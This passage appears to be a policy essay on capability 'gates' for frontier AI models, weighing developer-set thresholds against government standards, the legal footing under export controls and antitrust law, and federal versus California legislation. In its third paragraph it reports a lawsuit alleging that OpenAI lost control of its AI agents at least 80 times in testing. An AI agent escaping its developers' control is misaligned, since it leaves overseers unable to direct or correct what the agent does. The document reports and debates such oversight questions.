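The people proposing gates run the companies that gates would restrict, so they could choose a limit that suited them. OpenAI's proposed measure doesn't count progress in reinforcement learning, so a company that was unusually good at reinforcement learning would be least restricted by a limit on loss. A limit at the present frontier would stop the leader while the others caught up, which gives companies that are behind a reason to support it. Small developers might suffer most if proving a safeguard required expensive tests.

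This is a good reason not to let developers set the thresholds alone, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong. ARI says each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI wants the government to have the final say on standards, with developers giving technical advice.

Government control is also dangerous, as the June interventions made obvious. Officials who can hold back a model without stating a standard can use that power to punish a company or favour its competitor. ARI therefore wants clear standards and a fair procedure for restricting a model. If the law named the capability, the safeguard and the deadline for an official decision, companies could prepare and courts could review the decision. Some of the evidence would have to stay secret, so judges would probably need to read it in private.

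The legal basis for holding back models is uncertain without a new law. Export controls let the government restrict who uses a model, but Congress wrote them for trade with other countries. Companies might break antitrust law by agreeing to hold back better products, as the Justice Department thought carmakers had done with emission controls in the 1960s. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm only after it has happened. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing.

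Congress could settle the question, and Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress doesn't, California may act first. Its administration has recommended a power to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. A legislature that adopted the idea would have to choose a measure for the cap and decide which safeguard would lift it and how far the state could apply it to research that a company moves out of state.
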